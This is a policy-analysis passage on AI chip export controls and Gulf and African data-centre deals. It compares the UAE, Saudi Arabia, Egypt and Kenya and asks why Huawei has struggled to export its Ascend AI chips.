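The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the upgrade partly to Emirati support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also mentions that the UAE renewed its commitment to match its domestic AI investments with investments in American data centres.

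The rule now lets the Emirati military receive Nvidia's best chips without a licence, so the United States doesn't object in principle to an Arab army having them. An Egyptian system for the army would still need a licence, and population-wide surveillance would make that licence harder to get.

### Humain's American chips

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up Humain in May 2025 to build data centres and AI models. Humain announced its main agreements with chipmakers during Trump's visit to Riyadh that month. Nvidia was to supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, for data centres of up to 500 MW. AMD agreed to help build another 500 MW over the same period, at a cost of up to $10 billion.

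Those were plans, and Humain still needed export licences. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the Nvidia agreement alone would require about 250,000 chips. The November permission would cover only 14% of them, even if Humain used all of it for Nvidia's products. Saudi Arabia has not received an upgrade like the UAE's, so Humain will probably have to ask the US government for further approval several times.

The licences came with a condition about China. Semafor's *Chinese tech firms deepen ties in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Humain will not let anyone train Chinese frontier models on its computers, but will offer customers Chinese open models from its Saudi data centres. This fits the purpose of the controls, because a Chinese laboratory that trained a model in Riyadh would be using computing power it can't legally buy at home. If a Saudi bank runs a finished Chinese model on the same chips, the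 laboratory gains a user but no computing power.

Humain now plans more than 6 GW of capacity and says the work is on schedule despite the war. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that the company wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centres. At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, that would pay for about 83 MW, and the full 6 GW would cost $180 billion.

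### A Chinese model for Saudi Arabia

Humain unveiled an Arabic model called humain-m3 at a technology conference in Riyadh on 3 September 2026. The Chinese company MiniMax developed it, as Humain said in the headline of its announcement (2026). TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026) describes the model as commissioned by Humain and delivered by MiniMax.

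Humain-m3 has 428 billion weights, divided among many small sub-networks, and is based on MiniMax-M3, an open model from June. The developers trained it further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic material, according to Liu's *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A G42 company released a large language model designed specifically for Arabic, called Jais, in 2023, and Egypt launched another, Karnak, several months before humain-m3, so Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) is incorrect in describing humain-m3 as the first.

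Adapting an existing model in this way takes far less computing than training one from scratch. If every weight were active for every token, the extra training would need about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which the 1,408 training chips Huawei offered Egypt could do in about 70 days. If only a tenth of the weights were active for each token, which is plausible for a model of this design, the chips could do it in a week. Egypt could get a comparable Arabic model without a Gulf-sized data centre, though it would need engineers who could do the work.

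MiniMax's part in the project may also have breached the licence condition, depending on whose computers it used. If the company did the extra training on Humain's American chips, a Chinese laboratory was training a large model on hardware that Washington had approved on the understanding that this wouldn't happen, though Humain could reply that the model is Saudi. If MiniMax used its own computers, the condition wasn't breached, but Humain relied on Chinese computing as well as Chinese expertise.

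China gains less leverage from this than it would from selling chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese research institute, told Global Times that the Saudi partner gets infrastructure it can control and upgrade. Chen has a point, because once Humain holds the weights, MiniMax can't take them back, and Humain could replace them with another open model without changing its hardware. But Humain would still depend on MiniMax, or someone equally skilled, for a better version.

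In November Humain announced that it would own its whole AI stack, "engineered, operated and built in the Kingdom", and offer a model with 3 trillion weights there from December (Alhamawi 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). The chips in that stack are American designs and Humain's best-known new model came from China, although Humain may own the whole stack.

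### Is Chinese involvement "broader than it is deep"?

Lee bases her claim that Chinese involvement is "broader than it is deep" on the China Tracker, an Alhurra database that lists dozens of technology agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. Her examples include a 2020 agreement for Huawei to develop AI that reads Arabic script and speech, Alibaba Cloud's work on smart cities (which use sensors and AI to manage services such as traffic), and research partnerships with the search company Baidu. The largest deal with a published value is a $206 million joint venture from 2022 involving SenseTime, a Hong Kong company known for face recognition.

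She is right if depth means money spent on AI computing. Stargate UAE's budget is almost 150 times the value of the SenseTime venture. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon is building data centres worth $5.3 billion, while Tencent, one of China's largest cloud companies, has invested $150 million so far, according to Semafor.

But the count leaves a lot out. Many agreements have secret terms, so the largest published value may not be the largest deal. Lee describes the count as covering China's technology giants, which would exclude smaller companies such as MiniMax and WeRide. WeRide plans to have up to 10,000 robotaxis in Riyadh. Governments and companies also buy equipment through ordinary, unannounced orders. The Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that the telecoms operator Zain launched 5G in Saudi Arabia on Huawei's equipment. Many of the American figures also describe plans, such as the 5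 GW campus, of which 200 MW has been built.

Spending is also a poor measure of how hard a system is to remove, because the police may come to depend every day on city cameras that cost very little compared with an AI data centre. The Alhurra article on the Gulf, which draws on the same database, lists the UAE, Turkey and Saudi Arabia as the region's biggest buyers of Chinese surveillance technology. It also mentions Huawei's cloud data centres in Riyadh and finds no clear winner. Howard Shatz, an economist at the research organisation RAND, told Alhurra that "both are doing well". He said Chinese equipment was cheap, worked at least well enough and came with few political conditions.

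The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China must therefore be narrower than it sounds, or the country is carrying it out slowly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, SenseTime chose the UAE for its regional research headquarters. Surveillance systems of this kind use AI. Washington seems to care most about who can use the American chips, and to tolerate Chinese cameras and phone networks elsewhere in the country.

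The SenseTime venture supports this interpretation. The United States put SenseTime on the Entity List in October 2019, on the same day as iFlytek. Saudi Arabia formed a venture with SenseTime anyway, and three years later Washington approved chips for Humain. Egypt might also be able to sign a contract with iFlytek and keep its access to Nvidia, provided the two systems were separate. Huawei's offer, however, would combine its own chips and iFlytek's software in one system.

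Qatar also worked with Huawei. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with the company for a "smart campus" in Doha, with face-recognition gates and a sovereign cloud for news footage and government data, according to Defense One (2025). The United States still agreed in November 2026 to allow chip exports to Qatar worth tens of billions of dollars. It may have privately asked for changes to the Huawei system, but the partnership did not disqualify Qatar from receiving American chips.

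### How Egypt compares

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Large state funds | Large state fund, but Humain also wants outside investors | More than $165 billion of external debt |
| Electricity | Abundant | Abundant | Shortages in recent years |
| Scale | 200 MW built, 5 GW planned | More than 6 GW planned | 200 MW planned; Huawei's offer is about 3 MW |
| Standing in Washington | Major defence partner, preferred export group | Major non-NATO ally, licences required | Major non-NATO ally, licences required |
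| Offer in return | Investment in US data centres, fewer AI ties with China | Large orders, limits on Chinese training | Mainly a refusal of Huawei |

Egypt could afford Huawei's system but not a project like Stargate. Even Saudi Arabia is looking for partners and has delayed some of its largest construction projects.

Electricity, too, would limit only a much larger project. The full Abu Dhabi campus could use a quarter as much power as the UAE currently does (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). Egypt's peak demand is around 40 GW, so a 200 MW site would add about 0.5%, and Huawei's 3 MW would add a negligible amount. Egypt's problem is keeping the supply steady through the summer. Egypt's distance from Iran might appeal to cloud companies that have just seen missiles hit data centres in the Gulf, though none has publicly moved a project there for that reason.

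An Egyptian order for 400 B300s is too small to bring a chip company's chief executive to Cairo, but its size also makes it a small risk for Washington. If every one of those chips ended up in China, the loss would be about 1% of what G42 alone was allowed to buy in November 2025.

Formal alliances explain little about access to American chips. Saudi Arabia became a "major non-NATO ally", a status that brings military and financial privileges, after its crown prince met Trump in November 2025, according to Alhurra's *China Tracker*. The meeting also produced an agreement to sell the kingdom F-35 fighter jets. Egypt has been a major non-NATO ally since the 1980s and receives American military aid, which neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE needs, but it has not obtained a chip agreement. The UAE's more recent help in the war with Iran probably mattered more.

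The biggest difference between the UAE and Egypt is what each can offer the United States. The Commerce Department values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That is far more than official investment statistics show, so it may include pledges or holdings of shares and bonds, but Egypt could not match even a small part of it. Gulf funds were also discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Jim Lee, 2026). American AI companies therefore have their own reasons to ask Washington to treat the Gulf well, while few have similar reasons to lobby for Egypt.

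Adeli calls Washington's approach to the UAE "negotiated inclusion" and argues that Egypt doesn't yet fit it. Egypt's best leverage is Huawei's bid. Turning it down would deny Huawei what could be its first known Ascend export, and Egypt would give up much less than G42 did because it has no known Ascend cluster to remove. The Gulf precedents suggest that Egypt could ask for Nvidia chips in return and keep Huawei's phone networks and Cairo cloud. But it can make that trade only once, and if the United States wants more than a refusal, Egypt has no investment fund to add to the offer.

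## What happened in Kenya and other African countries?

In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion data centre for Kenya. In September 2026 the project was still stalled. The companies and the Kenyan government disagreed over electricity and who would pay for the computing. US export controls were probably not the obstacle, because AI chips don't normally need a US licence to go to Kenya. Huawei had already built a much smaller data centre, which the Kenyan government has used since 2022.

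### A showcase for American AI diplomacy

The Biden administration presented the project as a model of its AI diplomacy in Africa, according to Al-Eqtisadiah. The companies announced it during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, the first by an African leader in nearly two decades. G42 said the American and Emirati governments helped draft the letter of intent that the two companies signed with Kenya's technology ministry.

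G42 was to lead the fundraising and build the centre with local partners at Olkaria, about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi. Microsoft would run its Azure cloud there for customers across East Africa. All the power would be geothermal, from turbines driven by steam from wells in hot underground rock. Geothermal plants run day and night, so they suit a data centre better than solar or wind farms do. The $1 billion was also meant to cover a language model in Swahili and English, an innovation lab, training and internet cables.

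Kenya promised a "cloud-first" policy to encourage government bodies to move their computing to the cloud. The partners also planned a "trusted data zone", where foreign customers could store data in Kenya under their own countries' laws. The zone would have helped Microsoft sell to neighbouring governments.

The announcement didn't give the centre's size. Two months earlier, G42 and the Kenyan operator EcoCloud had announced a campus of 100 megawatts (MW) that could grow to 1 gigawatt (GW), according to DatacenterDynamics. *Kenya, UAE Companies Sign MoU on Mega Data Centre*, published by Kenya's presidency, mentioned only the larger figure, and so did Ruto when he later explained what had gone wrong.

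### Why the project stalled

In spring 2026 Ruto said he had learned that the data centre would need 1,000 MW, while the whole country had 3,000 MW. He said switching it on would mean cutting power to "half the country", according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). A thousand megawatts is a third of Kenya's capacity but over 40% of its peak demand of roughly 2,400 MW.

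But $1 billion would not have paid for a 1 GW data centre. Data centres usually cost about $10 million per megawatt, excluding chips, so $1 billion would cover about 100 MW. That would use about 3% of Kenya's capacity, which is a lot for one customer but wouldn't black out half the country. Ruto also had a political reason to stress the shortage. He was using the data centre to argue for raising $38 billion for energy and other large projects, and he faces an election in 2027.

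The other dispute was over how much capacity the Kenyan government would commit to paying for each year. Microsoft and G42 asked for a set amount, but the government couldn't promise as much as Microsoft wanted, Jaiswal (2026) reported for Reuters, citing Bloomberg. The size of the request isn't public, but a company that borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest and repaid it in ten equal annual instalments would need about $163 million a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff.

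Kenya's public sector spends far less than that on its own cloud provider, the Konza National Data Centre. The centre hosted 133 government institutions and 38 companies, and took in about 126 million shillings (roughly $1 million) a year, according to Konza Technopolis' *Konza Cloud Expansion and Smart City Facilities Feasibility Study Report* (2026). Microsoft could have found other customers among banks and neighbouring countries, and Konza may charge its government users very little. Even so, it was reasonable for Microsoft to want a guarantee and for Kenya to refuse one.

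Kenyan officials told Semafor that the technology ministry had taken a proposal to the National Treasury in 2025, but that the Treasury had not approved the funding. By August 2025, it was clear the centre would miss its May 2026 target. This fits the dispute over guaranteed payments, since any long-term commitment would have become a liability for the Treasury.

Accounts differ on whether the project will go ahead. Semafor considered it unlikely, but John Tanui, the senior official at the technology ministry, told Bloomberg that "it is not failed or withdrawn". Bloomberg also reported that the companies might build something smaller. In September, Microsoft appointed a government-relations specialist to lead its East African business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called Olkaria the company's "most stalled African project". The appointment might help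 restart negotiations, but there was no public sign of construction by early December.

### What Huawei built at Konza

Huawei built the Konza data centre in a planned technology city about 60 kilometres from Nairobi. AidData's *China Eximbank provides RMB 1.225 billion government concessional loan* reports that Huawei signed its contract in June 2017 and that the Chinese state bank agreed almost two years later to lend Kenya the money, about $185 million in 2023 prices. The loan has a fixed interest rate of 2% and runs for 19.5 years, with no principal repayments for the first seven.

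The loan also covered a communications network, traffic systems and surveillance. Konza now has 600 outdoor cameras and an operations centre where staff watch the city on shared dashboards. The system is similar to the one-screen city view that Huawei and iFlytek offered Egypt, but smaller.

Huawei's project was slow too. The Konza centre began operating in August 2022, more than five years after the contract, and much of the early delay came from waiting for the loan. Egypt should therefore be cautious about Huawei's 12-month schedule, especially if the purchase depends on Chinese credit.

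The Konza data centre isn't built for AI. *Addendum 3* (2026), the Kenyan National Treasury's answers to firms bidding for an advisory contract, puts the centre's capacity at 706 kilowatts, of which it uses about 300. The 2,008 chips Huawei offered Egypt would need about four times the centre's total capacity. Each Konza rack can supply 6 to 7.5 kilowatts, while a single server with eight Nvidia H100s can draw about 10.

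It is unclear when Kenya will add AI chips. On 30 March 2026, the National Treasury told bidders in *Addendum 2* (2026) that the expansion plans included GPU clusters. Two weeks later, it wrote that the plans did not explicitly include any and that Kenya would handle AI hardware separately. The later answer is more detailed and probably more reliable.

Huawei isn't certain to win the expansion. The feasibility study considered servers from Huawei and from Dell or HP, and the Treasury is considering links with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Kenya wants a private partner to finance, build and operate the new facilities before handing them over to the state. But Huawei has some advantage as the existing supplier. The planned software includes Cloud Container Engine, which is the name of a Huawei cloud product.

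Kenya adopted a cloud-first policy in 2024, as the Microsoft agreement had envisaged. The policy was supposed to bring Microsoft customers, but there is no Olkaria centre to move to, so government bodies have been moving to the data centre Huawei built at Konza. It hosted 145 of 451 institutions by April 2026.

Huawei has other ties in Kenya. Huawei Cloud says M-PESA, the mobile-money service, runs its operations hub on the company's cloud and handles 21 billion transactions a year in seven countries. In May 2026 Huawei agreed to help train and certify 2,000 people in government, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2026). KBC's *Kenya’s Deputy President hosts Huawei for landmark digital partnership talks* reported that Huawei representatives have also talked with the deputy president about expanding AI-ready data centres. None of this has led to a known Ascend sale.

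### The other Kenyan projects

Kenya is still attracting data centres, and the American company Oracle is close to opening a cloud region there. Oracle chose an existing Nairobi operator, iXAfrica, to host its equipment, and in November 2026 it met Tanui to discuss bringing the service online, according to Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government*. Renting space in an existing building lets Oracle start small and add servers as customers arrive.

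| Project | Main companies | Planned size | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkaria | Microsoft, G42 | 100 MW, later up to 1 GW | Stalled, September 2026 |
| Konza expansion | Private partner not yet chosen | 1–2 MW | Government seeking advisers, April 2026 |
| Tatu City | Nxtra, part of Airtel Africa | 44 MW | Due for completion in 2026 |
| Nairobi cloud region | Oracle, iXAfrica | unknown | Preparing to launch, November 2026 |
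| Mombasa | Amaco Energy Group | unknown | Proposed, August 2026 |

The Mombasa proposal is a response to the power shortage. Amaco, a Greek company, wants to spend $1.5 billion on an AI data centre that wouldn't use the national grid, as Whitehead reported in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa* (2026). Amaco wouldn't compete with Kenyan households for electricity, but it would have to build and run its own power supply and would still need customers.

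### South Africa

South Africa is an easier market because cloud companies already operate there. In April 2026 Microsoft announced $329 million to expand its cloud services in the country. The money will pay for land, better power and water supplies, and more capacity in its existing data-centre regions. Huawei has rented out cloud computing from Johannesburg since 2019, so customers can choose between an American cloud and a Chinese one. Huawei isn't known to have installed Ascend chips in South Africa.

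Cassava Technologies, which is to operate Egypt's planned Nvidia site, began its AI business in South Africa. In 2025 it said it would install about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs there, and about 12,000 over several years across South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Cassava rents the GPUs to African companies and researchers.

Cassava promised the South African capacity by June 2025 but only began installing it in March 2026, according to Williams. It is unclear how many of the 3,000 chips are now running. The nine-month delay is short compared with those at Olkaria and Konza, but Cassava was adding chips to a data-centre business it already had. In Egypt it must wait for a new site and new power lines. The first stage there could hold slightly more chips than the company originally planned for all five countries.

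### Africa's share of the world's computing

Africa has nearly 18% of the world's people but only 0.6% of its data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures that Williams cites. The continent has 360 MW in operation, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW in planning. If companies built all of it, Africa would have about 1.25 GW, a quarter of what the UAE plans for its Abu Dhabi campus.

These figures cover all data centres, most of which hold ordinary servers. Only about 5% of Africa's data centres are ready for AI, which generally means they have enough power and cooling for densely packed chips. If those are of average size, together they have about 18 MW, enough for some 12,000 H100s. Africa's share of the world's AI computing is therefore probably well below 0.6%. The first stage of Egypt's Nvidia site could roughly double the continent's AI-ready capacity.

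### Electricity, finance and customers

Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) argues that control of electricity, minerals and governance will shape African AI more than computing power will. Olkaria supports the point about electricity. Ruto wants Kenya to have 10,000 MW of generating capacity by 2030, which would more than triple its capacity in four years.

Electricity shortages are a bigger problem for Huawei than for Nvidia in large projects. By the estimates for Egypt's order, Ascend chips need three to four times as much electricity as Nvidia's B300s for the same training work. To match the training capacity of a 100 MW data centre with B300s, one with Huawei's chips would need at least 300 MW, a tenth of Kenya's generating capacity.

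Huawei's advantage is finance. Akwagyiram (2026), in *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa*, attributes Chinese companies' dominance to cheap credit from state banks and notes that Huawei has built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks. Western developers pay more to borrow because lenders consider Africa risky. Borrowing $1 billion on the terms of the Konza loan would cost only $20 million a year for seven years and about $91 million a year after that, compared with $163 million a year for the commercial loan in the earlier example.

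Cheap Chinese loans let a project start without enough paying customers, but the government still has to repay them if the project earns too little. In mid-2022, Kenya owed about 602 million yuan on the Konza project. The interest alone is about $1.7 million a year, which is more than the data centre earns, although the loan also paid for cameras and networks. AidData marks the loan as showing signs of financial distress because Kenya later restructured it.

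Demand is also hard to judge from official documents. According to the feasibility study for Konza, the centre is using almost 100% of its resources, but the Treasury's figures show that this is true only of storage. The centre uses 73% of its memory and 41% of its processing capacity. Heavy use of storage is weak evidence that Kenyan agencies would pay for thousands of AI chips.

allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) reports that some experts conclude African countries should build smaller data centres closer to their users. Smaller centres make sense for running trained models, which doesn't need thousands of linked chips. Huawei could also compete in this market, because a centre of a few megawatts uses few of its scarce chips, and the chips' higher electricity use matters less at that size.

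### Why Egypt isn't another Kenya

Egypt's electricity system is much larger than Kenya's. Even the full 200 MW planned for the Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy site would add only about 0.5% to Egypt's peak demand, while the first 100 MW at Olkaria would have added about 4% to Kenya's. Egypt has also had blackouts, but one data centre wouldn't force it to choose between powering computing and supplying households.

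Egypt's tender also differs commercially from the Kenyan project. In Kenya, Microsoft wanted the government to guarantee demand for a cloud it hadn't asked to buy. The Egyptian government asked suppliers for a system and would presumably pay for it however much its agencies later used the chips, so an American consortium that won the tender would have a paying customer from the start.

Huawei's plans for Egypt are also more advanced than its plans elsewhere in Africa. In Zambia, for example, it has signed a memorandum that includes a joint feasibility study for a national AI data centre and training for 5,000 people by 2028, according to ITWeb Africa's *Zambia signs pact with Huawei to drive AI-powered e-gov't* (2026). Huawei's offer to Egypt includes chip counts and a construction schedule.

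The Kenyan delay is a more useful warning for Egypt's privately financed projects. The Vodafone venture has some advantages over Olkaria, since it plans to start small and Vodafone already has corporate customers in Egypt. But for both that venture and the Aedan Looking Glass and Magnom Properties project, a power agreement and a contract with a large customer would be much better evidence of progress than another signing ceremony.

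Washington can help with licences and loans through its AI exports programme. But Olkaria always had political support, since two governments helped to draft its first agreement. A lender will want to know who will pay for the computing each year, and Microsoft couldn't get a satisfactory answer in Kenya.

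## Why has Huawei struggled to export AI chips, and are US efforts the cause?

US export controls are probably the main reason Huawei's AI chips are scarce and slower than Nvidia's, and those weaknesses help explain why the Gulf states showed so little interest in the chips. There is much less evidence that American warnings or sales efforts have stopped individual deals. Malaysia's retraction in 2025 is the only likely example. Meanwhile, Chinese AI models have spread quickly abroad, and many can run on American chips.

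### What "working" could mean

Limiting the spread of Chinese AI could mean keeping Chinese chips out of third countries, getting more American chips into them, reducing the use of Chinese models and cloud services, or preventing the sale of surveillance systems. The 2022 chip controls were instead meant to slow AI development inside China, and any effect on Huawei's exports was a by-product.

How well the United States is doing depends on which of these aims Washington cares about. No foreign buyer had publicly confirmed a delivery of Ascend chips by early December 2026, so it is doing well if the aim is to keep them out. American chips are going to the Gulf in large numbers, but Microsoft's project in Kenya has stalled. Chinese models are gaining users, and Gulf governments that buy Nvidia's chips still buy Chinese cameras.

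A single policy can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 23% of China's computing power this year is rented abroad. About two-thirds of that is in Southeast Asia, so strict enforcement there could affect about 15% of China's computing power.

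But the rule could also reduce sales of American chips. Garcia Herrero estimates that Chinese owners or tenants account for 32% of data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, or up to 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. If those tenants leave and American cloud companies don't replace them, data centres in the region will need fewer Nvidia chips, and some operators may try Huawei's.

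A similar conflict could arise in Egypt. If Washington refused to license Nvidia chips for a police surveillance system and Egypt bought Huawei's instead, China would export more chips and the US fewer, with no reduction in surveillance. If Washington granted the licence, Nvidia would make the sale, but the police would still get their system unless the licence restricted its use.

A small chip sale can also be important. Bloomberg wrote that a Malaysian decision to rely on Huawei would be "a major victory for Chinese AI technology" (reprinted in Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Even if Malaysia spent half its budget on chips, the order would be less than 1% of Huawei's annual output, but it would matter because other governments could point to it as an example.

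### Five explanations for the missing exports

A chip shortage may explain what Huawei has offered abroad, but not why nobody is known to have bought it. A shortage would lead Huawei to offer foreign buyers small quantities or older models, and to sell more abroad as its output grew. That partly fits what happened, since Huawei offered only the older 910B abroad in 2025 and its newest series a year later, when its output had nearly doubled. But the Egyptian order is only about 0.13% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026, so it could fill seven orders of that size by exporting 1%.

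Fear of American penalties should make interested buyers back out after a warning, especially if they do a lot of business with the United States. Malaysia appeared to do this in May 2025, but it then returned to the 910C, a chip named in the warning. Huawei also bid in Egypt more than a year after the warning came out. Stan notes that no government has yet tested the warning by openly defying it. The effect of fear is hard to measure, because an official's decision to rule out Huawei on a lawyer's advice never makes the news. Earlier sales also provide little basis for comparison, since Huawei had barely begun to sell Ascend chips abroad before the warning.

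If Huawei has struggled to export AI chips because the American offer is better, countries with good access to Nvidia's chips should choose Nvidia, and countries without it should be Huawei's best customers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia fit the first prediction. Thailand fits the second less well, because it had no American deal on the Gulf's scale when Huawei approached it in 2025, and no sale has come to light there either.

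Buyers who object to the chips' performance and software should be more willing to use Huawei's chips to run models than to train them, and their interest should grow as the chips improve. Garcia Herrero estimates that Huawei's 950DT and a chip from its Chinese rival Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI rates the 950DT slightly higher. Many Chinese customers find Ascend chips good enough, but they have limited access to Nvidia's. No foreign government has published a test of the chips or publicly rejected them for technical reasons.

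Some governments may be using Huawei mainly to get better terms from Washington. A government doing this would let its interest become known, delay a decision, and buy American chips once the terms improved. Egypt and Malaysia have both gone months without announcing a choice, but neither publicised its interest in 2026, and the news came from unnamed people in both cases. If Malaysia was bargaining, it has gained little so far. Two months after its interest in the 910C became public, Washington required Malaysian companies to apply for licences to buy advanced American chips.

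The table compares these predictions with what happened in five countries.

| Explanation | Egypt | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | Poor fit: Huawei offered all 2,008 | Partial fit: only older chips for sale | Partial fit: only older chips for sale | Partial fit: 950 series scarce, 910C available | No known Ascend offer |
| Fear of US penalties | Unclear: Huawei bid after the warning | Partial fit: access to US chips at stake | Partial fit: access to US chips at stake | Good fit in 2025, weaker in 2026 | No known Ascend offer |
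| Better American offer | Unclear: no confirmed rival bid | Good fit | Good fit | Poor fit: Nvidia already in use | Poor fit: American project stalled |
| Weaker chips and software | Unclear: no decision | Good fit: no interest in the 910B | Partial fit: talks, but no known deal | Partial fit: Huawei offered steep discounts | No known Ascend offer |
| Bargaining | Partial fit: decision still open | Poor fit: US deals came first | Poor fit: US deals came first | Partial fit: talks with both sides | No known Ascend offer |

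A buyer like the UAE, which expected hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, could equally well have turned down a few thousand 910Bs because they were slower, because there were too few of them, or because buying them might upset Washington. The timing helps a little to separate these explanations, since G42 was already removing its Huawei hardware in 2023, well before the warning about Ascend chips. The prospect of getting American chips therefore probably influenced it more than the threat of a penalty. A large offer of 950-series chips to a Gulf buyer would test the explanations better, but Huawei doesn't have enough of them to make one.

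Saudi Arabia's case is harder to interpret because its talks with Huawei went further. A state-backed fund had offered to divest from China if Washington asked, which suggests it worried about the American reaction. But the Saudis later commissioned an Arabic model from a Chinese company, so they were not avoiding Chinese AI in general.

Malaysia is the best evidence both for and against the idea that fear of the US deters buyers from Huawei. American pressure most likely caused the retraction in 2025, but the renewed interest in 2026 suggests that the warning had lost some of its force, that officials were bargaining, or both. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's statements since then fit either explanation. A purchase despite the warning would show that it had lost force, while a switch to Nvidia on better terms would show that officials had been bargaining.

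In Egypt there is not yet a failure to explain, because the tender may still be open.

A sixth possible explanation is that some countries have little demand for large AI clusters from any supplier. In Kenya, Microsoft's project stalled over payment and electricity, even though American chips can normally be exported there without a licence. Huawei would face the same shortage of paying customers. The absence of Ascend chips in much of Africa may therefore not be due to American pressure or a preference for Nvidia.

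### How much did American controls contribute?

American policy partly caused two of these problems, the shortage of chips and their weak performance. Huawei's first data-centre Ascend chip, the 910, came out in 2019, when TSMC could still manufacture it. Its rated speed at 16-bit arithmetic was about twice that of Nvidia's V100, then the leading AI chip. New American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. By 2026, Huawei's newest chips had about half the 8-bit speed of an Nvidia chip from 2022.

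The 910's rated speeds overstate its performance in practice, and Nvidia would probably still have led without the export controls. Nvidia released its CUDA software more than a decade before Huawei released CANN, so the controls didn't create Nvidia's software advantage. But Huawei had a competitive chip design before it lost its manufacturer, so the controls explain the hardware gap better than a lack of engineering skill does.

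Controls on memory now seem to limit Huawei's chip output more than controls on chipmaking machines do. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them.

Even with many defects, 20,000 wafers a month would yield enough dies for slightly more chips than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A wafer holds about 80 dies the size of those in the 910C. If only 18% of them worked, the figure in Epoch AI's example, SMIC would still produce about 290,000 good dies a month, enough for 1.7 million two-die chips a year. Without enough memory, though, Huawei can't turn those dies into finished 910Cs or 950DTs.

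The controls on chipmaking and memory therefore probably reduced Huawei's exports more than the Ascend warning did. The controls left Huawei with few chips to offer the Gulf in 2025 and many customers waiting in China. They don't prevent a sale as small as the one proposed in Egypt, and US efforts to promote American chips aren't known to have prevented it either.

### Chinese models on American chips

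The controls on Ascend chips do not directly affect Chinese open-weight models, since many can also run on American chips. A ministry that installs DeepSeek on Nvidia chips increases the use of both American hardware and Chinese software. Humain already offers this combination in Saudi Arabia.

The best-known figure for the use of Chinese models is their share on the OpenRouter marketplace, which is over 54%. DeepSeek led the increase, according to CNN. The figure is worldwide, so it doesn't show how much of the growth was in Egypt, Malaysia or any other third country. It could also overstate or understate Chinese models' share of total use, because it leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and organisations that run downloaded Chinese models on their own machines.

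The chip restrictions that limited Huawei's sales also helped push Chinese developers towards open models, which compete with American AI services and are much harder to control.

Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project expected the United States to keep the profits from AI while China gained the users. He compared the AI race to the phone market, where he said Apple has fewer users than its rivals but takes 90% of the profits. In a country like Egypt, Nvidia could earn more from a cluster of its chips than the Chinese developer whose free model runs on it.

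Chinese models could still help Huawei later, because a government that already uses one adapted to Ascend chips would have less software to change if it bought Huawei's hardware. The only known foreign plan to combine Chinese models with Huawei chips on a national scale is the Malaysian project of 2025. TheCUBE Research recommends that buyers instead host open models on American hardware, because a country that controls its own model can change suppliers more easily.

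### Sell American AI before Huawei can scale

The Trump administration's main argument for exporting American AI is that Huawei's shortage won't last. Countries that build on American chips now would find it expensive to switch later, while those that have to wait may start with Huawei and become just as hard to win over. David Sacks made this argument in 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, and so did Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huawei expects its supply to catch up with demand around 2029. If it does, American companies have about three years to win customers first.

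The argument is strong for a country such as Egypt, which has little AI computing and no obvious way to use it against the United States, but much weaker for China. In December 2025, DigiTimes cited reports that Huawei's rapid progress was a major reason Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips there. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce until at least 2028, enough to build AI data centres around the world that compete with American ones.

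An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so three million H200s would equal roughly 3.4 times the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Chinese companies that got them would need fewer Ascends. Huawei could export the rest, which could make it harder to sell American chips in Egypt.

Supporters of the sales can reply that every Chinese developer who stays with Nvidia is one fewer customer helping Huawei improve its software. Beijing may agree, since DigiTimes also reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

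### Restrict the chips more tightly

The Council on Foreign Relations sees Huawei's problems as a reason to keep US export controls. It argues that Huawei "is evidence that the controls are working", because China's demand for computing is growing faster than its ability to make chips. Some American lawmakers want to go further. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reported in November that they were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

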